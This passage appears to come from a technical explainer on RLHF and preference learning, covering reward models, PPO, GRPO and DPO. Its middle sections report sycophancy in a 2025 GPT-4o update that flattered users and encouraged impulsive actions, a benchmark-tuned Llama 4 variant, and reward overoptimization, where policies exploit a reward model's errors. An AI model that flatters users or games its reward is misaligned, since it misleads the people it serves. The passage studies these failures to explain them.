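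The claim looks weaker on objective tests. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on sets of increasing size and measured their accuracy in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. A handful of examples was enough to set the style, but accuracy kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law. They also found that suitable fine-tuning made models better at taking in new facts and using them to answer multi-step questions.

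Training on long written-out reasoning is the hardest case to classify. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on about 800 worked solutions. The model solved more than half the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data solved 6.5%. The researchers read this as support for a version of LIMA's claim, that the model already had the knowledge and a few good examples taught it to use that knowledge. But if working through a problem at length and checking each step decides whether the answer is correct, it is "style" only in a very broad sense. Olmo 3's reasoning SFT raises the same difficulty, since it improved a later model that answers without writing out reasoning.

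LIMA's hypothesis therefore holds up best for what the paper tested: a small set of demonstrations, and general chat prompts whose answers people judge by reading. If it is extended to all training after pretraining, it conflicts with the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss, unless "style" includes the ability to solve problems that the earlier model could not.

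## Learning from comparisons: the preference pair and the reward model

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write, or at least select, a good answer. Comparing two answers is often easier. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. Few readers could write the ideal poem, and no program can check for it, but most could say which of the two they like better. RLHF turns these judgments into a training signal.

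### The preference pair

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers to it and a judgment of which is better. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and write them as $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser. In classic RLHF, a recent checkpoint of the model generates both answers and a paid labeler compares them.

In the cat's-name example, fine-tuning on Miso made Luna and Pepper less likely, although nobody had objected to either. Suppose a labeler instead compares Miso with Invoice and picks Miso. The labeler has judged Invoice to be the worse of the two, which is information the SFT loss could not use, and has made no judgment about Luna or Pepper.

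The preferred answer in a comparison may still be wrong. If a labeler has to choose between Invoice and Spreadsheet as a name for a cat, the chosen name will be a bad one. Lambert points out that even when every answer in a comparison is wrong, a model can learn from a careful judgment of which is less wrong.

Labelers often record more detail about their preferences than training uses. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The team then reduced each grade to a winner and a loser. According to the RLHF Book, Meta tried to keep the extra information in Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the labeler's preference was strong. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training grew.

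### From comparisons to scores

To get from many separate judgments to a score for each answer, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. If each strength is written as $e^r$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, and the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt $x$ have rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, the formula becomes

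$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The middle expression is a softmax over two answers, just as a language model's output is a softmax over its vocabulary. The loss is again minus the log-probability of what actually happened, in this case the labeler's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

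Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the loss is 0.37. The derivative of the loss is −0.31 for the chosen answer's reward and +0.31 for the rejected one's, because the model gave the opposite choice a probability of 0.31. A gradient step therefore pushes the first reward up and the second down equally strongly. The table compares this case with three others.

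| Reward of chosen answer | Reward of rejected answer | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Push on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 101.2 | 100.4 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two rows differ only in their rewards, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. Adding a constant to both rewards changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore determine how much better one goldfish poem is than another, but they don't determine a zero point, or whether a poem with a reward of 2 is better than a proof with a reward of 1. The size of a difference is meaningful, since each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

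*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also notes that the choice of pairs limits what the rewards can capture. For instance, if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn a coarse preference about format and nothing about subtle factual errors.

### A second network learns from the labels

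In classic RLHF, people's preference labels train a separate network, the reward model, and never directly change the language model's weights, though short accounts often describe the preferences as training the language model itself.

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model from a GPT-3 model already trained with SFT. They removed its last layer, which produces the logits, and trained the network to output a single number instead. In the usual design, a small new layer computes this number from the internal values at the answer's last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. Training then backpropagates the loss on each pair through this network and updates its weights.

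The policy is trained only later, when it generates new answers and the reward model's scores for them determine how the policy's weights change. DPO does not use a separate reward model.

The reward model and the policy need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion weights throughout, even for their largest policy, which had 175 billion, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

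A reward model is useful because it can score any number of answers that no labeler has read. But its scores are predictions and may be wrong for answers unlike those in the comparisons.

### InstructGPT's comparisons

OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Most of the answers came from models after SFT, and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

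Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, an answer could contribute to eight separate gradient steps, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same step and averaging their losses. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each answer only once.

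The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but not given the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test the reward model, the team divided the training labelers into five groups, trained the model on four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. It was 69.6% accurate for the group left out and 72.4% accurate for the labelers it was trained on, so most of what it had learned carried over to other people from the same pool.

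An accuracy of 72% is closer to the maximum than it looks, because no predictor can be right every time when labelers disagree. The best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If labelers all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, 72.6% agreement means that even a perfect predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, always predicting the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore between less than one and about eleven percentage points below the best possible accuracy, assuming that the labelers were similar to one another and that the pairs in the two measurements were equally difficult.

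The labels also depended on the instructions. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. They therefore judged the finished policy by different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

### Can one number represent people's preferences?

Lambert traces the use of a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing one numerical utility. One condition is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. In Lambert's view, the preferences labelers express meet essentially none of the conditions. These preferences change over time and with the framing of the question, can be intransitive, and combine many qualities such as accuracy,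 tone and length.

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce it. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, although the true figure is 67%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. The paper also shows that cycles arise under mild conditions, but this result assumes a probabilistic model of how people rank answers, so it doesn't establish how common cycles are in real comparison data.

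Divided preferences can make rewards misleading even when there is no cycle. Suppose that 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer about a medicine, while the other 40% have a condition that makes a longer answer with a warning far more valuable to them. If each labeler picks the answer that suits them, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although the longer one might do more good in total. The labels record only which answer won, not how much it mattered. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites the general result that, when preferences depend on something the reward model can't observe and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average chance of winning instead of their average value.

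The paper's experiments suggest that the choice of pairs matters too, although they tested models that predict the outcomes of actions, not chat assistants. When most candidates came from the model's own predictions, the fitted ranking differed even from the ranking by average chance of winning in 107 of 153 conditions. RLHF also takes most of its pairs from a model's own output.

The practical case for Bradley–Terry is that an approximate score can still improve a model a great deal. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and people who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. A score that badly misrepresented typical preferences would be unlikely to produce this result. But a win rate is an average over people, so it can be high even if the score served a minority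 badly. The objection from divided preferences therefore still stands. Cyclic preferences seem a smaller practical worry unless someone shows that they are frequent.

### Length, politeness and flattery

A label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the better answers in a dataset are usually more detailed or more polite, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding detail and politeness even where they don't help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the loss, which includes the labeler's verdict but not the qualities that led to it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

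Some of these tastes come from people themselves. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, says that users on average prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers. Meta had entered a special version, tuned for the site's voters, that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the site later added it.

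A fuller answer is often more useful, and a pleasant style has some value, so a preference for longer or warmer answers is not always a mistake. It becomes a problem when training increases length or warmth beyond the point where people benefit.

OpenAI ran into this with real users after releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Lambert notes that the update had looked good on OpenAI's benchmarks and that users in a trial preferred it, although some expert testers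 thought it "felt off".

Thumbs ratings judge one answer at a time, so this was not a failure of the Bradley–Terry formula. But it is good evidence for the wider objection, because the ratings came from real users and the reward still led to behaviour that OpenAI considered harmful.

### How optimization exploits a reward model's errors

A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still be a poor target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, which the table below completes with assumed values. A policy writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to quality. Suppose only the bad answer has this feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward model ranks the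 two common answers correctly but gives the rare bad answer the highest reward.

Optimization multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

| Optimization | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
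| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises with every row of the table, while the quality rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Researchers call this overoptimization. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the policy would score well on new prompts too, but a higher score no longer means higher quality.

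Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of them. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

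They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept climbing under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

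$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. Their values differ by method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team fitted this curve to data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

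Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimization leads to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was better may keep rewarding length in answers so long that the rule no longer holds. They had seen policies in the same setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, stronger selection would partly favor the noise but still raise the gold score.

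In standard RLHF, the reward model is trained on comparisons of the SFT model's answers, but the policy differs from the SFT model after the first update. According to an analysis in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this mismatch can keep RLHF from reaching the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the SFT model. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model, using the labels already collected, to make it more accurate on the current policy's answers. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward than those trained with the standard method.

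In 2026, researchers worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured as a KL divergence. The reasoning behind the first term is simple. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so at best it allows a developer to pick the best of $2M$. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best one rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the limit by only about 40%. Letting the policy move much further than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

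In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, far better than growth proportional to $M$ or its square root. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula. The trend persisted when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

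Both this experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. The results therefore apply to RLHF to the extent that the gap between a proxy and a larger reward model resembles the gap between a reward model and people. They also don't measure the gap between what labelers pick and what is actually good for them, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update. Still, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same rise and fall across model sizes and training methods, including methods without a separate reward model.

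### When an AI makes the comparison

A language model can judge preference pairs in place of a person. The developer gives it the prompt, the two answers and written instructions for judging them, and asks for a verdict. One widely used set of instructions tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. Developers can then train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the verdicts exactly as they would on human labels. They can also use the judge as the reward model, although the RLHF Book reports that such judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models in tests of reward models.

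Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost at least $33,000 with people and less than $330 with a model. Olmo 3's preference stage used no human comparisons, which is typical of open models because few teams outside the large companies can afford to collect human data.

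Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. For example, AI judges tend to favour their own writing. The rule understates human bias, though, since people favour long and flattering answers. The distinction between noise and bias matters because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns a consistent bias like any other preference, and more data makes it learn that bias more reliably.

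An AI judge's preferences can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a language model as a collection of perspectives, each with its own consistent ranking. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single one. One judge's labels may therefore conflict in the same way as labels from a divided group of people.

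Early studies suggested that AI feedback could replace human feedback entirely, especially for chat. Later studies, which also tested reasoning, found that it works best to have people judge the hard comparisons and a model judge most of the others. Large companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage and don't disclose what share of the comparisons behind their latest models came from people.

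## Turning a preference into a change of weights

A trained reward model can score any answer, but the score alone does not determine how the policy's weights should change. In pretraining and SFT, the loss is the negative log-probability of a given text, so backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to the weights directly. The reward, however, is for an answer sampled from the policy, and backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning therefore estimates the gradient from many sampled answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by rewriting the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities.

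### Why backpropagation stops at a sampled answer

The goal is a high expected reward. For a prompt $x$ this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$.

The policy that names a cat gives Luna and Pepper probabilities of 0.30 each, Miso 0.20, Milo 0.15 and Invoice 0.05. It samples Miso, and the reward model scores that name 3. Slightly different weights would make Miso a little more or less likely, but the same random draw would almost always produce the same name, with the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to the policy's weights is therefore zero. The reward model is a neural network and has derivatives, but its input is a list of whole tokens, which can't change gradually from Miso to Luna. When the reward comes from a program that checks an answer, there may be no derivatives at all.

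Some random outputs can be differentiated. A number drawn from a normal distribution equals the mean plus the standard deviation times some noise, and that expression has a derivative with respect to the mean. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for normal distributions but showed that it fails in general for a unit that outputs only 0 or 1. Choosing a token from a vocabulary has the same problem.

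### The log-derivative identity

The expected reward, unlike a single score, does change smoothly with the weights, because the probabilities do:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum over all possible texts. If each term contained the factor $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, however, the sum would be an average over the policy's own answers, and a sample of answers would be enough to estimate it. The chain rule supplies the missing factor. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and

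$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The policy samples an answer, and the reward model gives it a score, which only has to be a number. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the optimizer updates the weights along that gradient multiplied by the score.

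Williams named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that its average step points in a direction that increases the expected reward. He also showed that ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient when only a network's outputs are random, as in a language model.

The estimate can use only answers that the policy produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an exact film quotation and rewarded them only when they produced it. One model, which already wrote the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that wrote it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. Rewarding near misses as well can solve this problem. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiment is an example of RLVR. In RLHF, the reward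 model gives every answer a graded score, so the policy is less likely to get no signal at all, but it still can't learn from an answer it never writes.

### Baselines and advantages

If all the rewards are positive, the recipe makes every sampled answer more likely, including the bad ones. It works on average because good answers get larger pushes, but individual steps are very noisy. The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward:

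$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The average stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on which answer the policy sampled. The subtracted part is $b \sum_y \pi \nabla \log \pi = b \sum_y \nabla \pi = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of a constant is zero.

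The advantage, $A = r - b$, is how much better the answer scored than expected. When the baseline is near the average reward, answers that score above average have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely and the rest less likely.

In the cat example, if each good name has a reward of 3 and Invoice has a reward of 1, the average reward is 2.9. The table shows the push on the sampled name's logit.

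| Sampled name | Probability | Reward | Push without baseline | Push with baseline 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.30 | 3 | +2.10 | +0.07 |
| Pepper | 0.30 | 3 | +2.10 | +0.07 |
| Miso | 0.20 | 3 | +2.40 | +0.08 |
| Milo | 0.15 | 3 | +2.55 | +0.09 |
| Invoice | 0.05 | 1 | +0.95 | −1.81 |

Without a baseline, sampling Invoice makes Invoice more likely. Invoice's logit still falls on average, but only because the other names are sampled more often and each of those samples lowers it. The average change to Invoice's logit is −0.095 with or without a baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance of the step, summed over the five logits, from 6.3 to 0.2. A developer without a baseline would need about 30 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

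Williams' theorem holds for any valid baseline, so it can't be used to choose between them. He concluded from experiments that a baseline which tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes the result. He also warned that the method can settle permanently on a worse choice after an unlucky run of samples, even though the average step always goes in a direction that increases expected reward.

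### From one score to many tokens

The RLHF Book contrasts the per-token update of SFT with RLHF, which adjusts whole responses. The score does apply to the whole response, but the change still reaches the weights through individual tokens. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient for one answer is

$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

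and every token gets the same multiplier. If an answer has 200 good tokens and one wrong date, and its advantage is −0.5, the step makes all 201 tokens less likely in their contexts. The good tokens recover only because they also appear in other answers that score well, while the wrong date mostly appears in answers that score badly. Williams described this as spreading credit or blame uniformly, and found learning especially slow in such cases.

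A value network can assign credit more precisely by estimating at each position, from the prompt and the tokens so far, what reward the answer will eventually receive. Suppose it predicts 1.0 before the answer begins, 1.1 after a good first sentence and 0.3 after a second sentence with an invented fact, and the final reward is 0.4. The changes are +0.1, −0.8 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6, the difference between the final reward and the first prediction. The second sentence gets most of the penalty. These changes are only as reliable as the network's predictions, so the usual method, generalized advantage estimation, blends them with the difference between the final reward and the prediction at each position.

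### One iteration of PPO

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and others published in 2017. PPO adds a safeguard that makes it possible to take several gradient steps on one batch of answers. One iteration runs as follows:

1. **Sampling.** The policy writes an answer to each prompt in the batch. The program stores the probability the policy gave each token, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
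2. **Reward.** The reward model reads each prompt with its finished answer and returns one score.
3. **KL penalty.** At each token, the program subtracts $\beta\,(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t))$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The reward model's score is added at the last token.
4. **Value estimate.** The value network predicts the remaining reward at each position, and the program turns rewards and predictions into an advantage $A_t$ for each token.
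5. **Clipped ratio.** For each token, the program computes $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$, which shows how far the token's probability has moved since sampling, and then the objective below.
6. **Step.** The optimizer changes the policy to raise the objective, and the value network to improve its predictions. After a few such steps, the program discards the answers and the next iteration begins.

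$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. On the first step after sampling, all the ratios equal one and the gradient is the ordinary $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when sampled, then in later steps it stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.08 with a negative one. Its probability can still move further, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

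The per-token penalties sum over the answer to $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, whose average is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Unlike the reward model's score, the penalty depends on the policy's weights, which adds a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ to the gradient. This term is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

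### Four networks and InstructGPT's settings

PPO keeps four networks in use at once. The table gives their sizes for the largest InstructGPT.

| Network | Role | Weights | Changes during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | 175 billion | Yes |
| Value network | Predicts the reward from each position | 6 billion | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | 6 billion | No |
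| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | 175 billion | No |

Together they hold about 362 billion weights. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model helps train both the policy and the value network. In InstructGPT, the value network also started as a copy of the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy for 256,000 episodes. An episode was one prompt and one sampled answer, so the policy answered each of the 31,000 prompts about eight times. Each iteration used 512 answers, split into eight groups of 64, and took one gradient step on each group. Training therefore took 500 iterations and 4,000 gradient steps. The clip range $\epsilon$ was 0.2, the sampling temperature was 1, and late rewards counted as much as early ones.

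The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.02, so doubling a token's probability relative to the reference model reduced the reward by about 0.014 points. An answer lost one point when the policy gave it a log-probability 50 higher than the reference model did. The policy could therefore diverge far from the reference model on long answers if the reward model scored the result higher.

RLHF lowered scores on several academic benchmarks. The team tried to prevent this in the model with 1.3 billion weights by raising the penalty coefficient to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, but the scores still fell and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining gradients into the updates worked better.

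### GRPO: a group average instead of a value network

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, drops the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. Common versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer again gets the same advantage, and a group whose answers all score the same gives no signal. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as PPO's clipped objective with this baseline. GRPO became popular with automatically checked answers, but it also works with a reward model's scores.

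### The optimum of the penalized objective

PPO approaches its goal by many small steps, but the goal itself has an exact formula. With the KL penalty, the quantity to maximize for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings both parts under one logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

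The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. This is the same reweighting as in the example of overoptimization, where $\lambda$ played the part of $\beta$.

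For the cat's name with $\beta = 1$, the reweighting cuts Invoice from 5% to 0.7%. The good names have equal rewards, so they keep their proportions relative to each other as Luna rises from 30% to 31% and Miso from 20% to 21%. A smaller $\beta$ would make Invoice even rarer.

A short program could compute $\pi^*$ directly for a five-name vocabulary. For real answers, $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts, so developers can't calculate it, and the formula alone doesn't give them a model to sample from.

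### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without computing $Z$. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

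$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

Both answers in a pair are already written, so backpropagation can reach the weights. Training needs no sampling and only two networks, the policy and the frozen reference. A developer can compute the reference's log-probabilities once, before training starts.

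The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The optimizer moves against this gradient, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the second pushes the rejected answer's down. The sigmoid in front sets the strength of both pushes. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the preferred answer later has an implicit reward of 0.2 and the rejected one −0.3, the weight falls to 0.38. If the rejected answer instead has the higher of those two rewards, the weight rises to 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model's text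 to degenerate.

"Wrong order" here refers to the order of the implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference. A policy can therefore still give the rejected answer the higher probability when the weight is already small.

The coefficient $\beta$, usually set to 0.1, also determines how far a pair should move the policy. If 73% of labelers prefer one answer, the log-odds are 1, and the loss is lowest when the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities has grown by 1/0.1 = 10, which multiplies the ratio itself by about 22,000. Most pairs in real data have a single label, and the loss for such a pair alone has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it further.

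### When both probabilities fall

Researchers have repeatedly seen DPO make both answers in a pair less likely, even the preferred one, with the rejected answer falling faster. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 20, the gap grows by 15 and the loss goes down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it isn't limited to the training pairs.

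In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and studied it in a very small case. They asked a model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair. The figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

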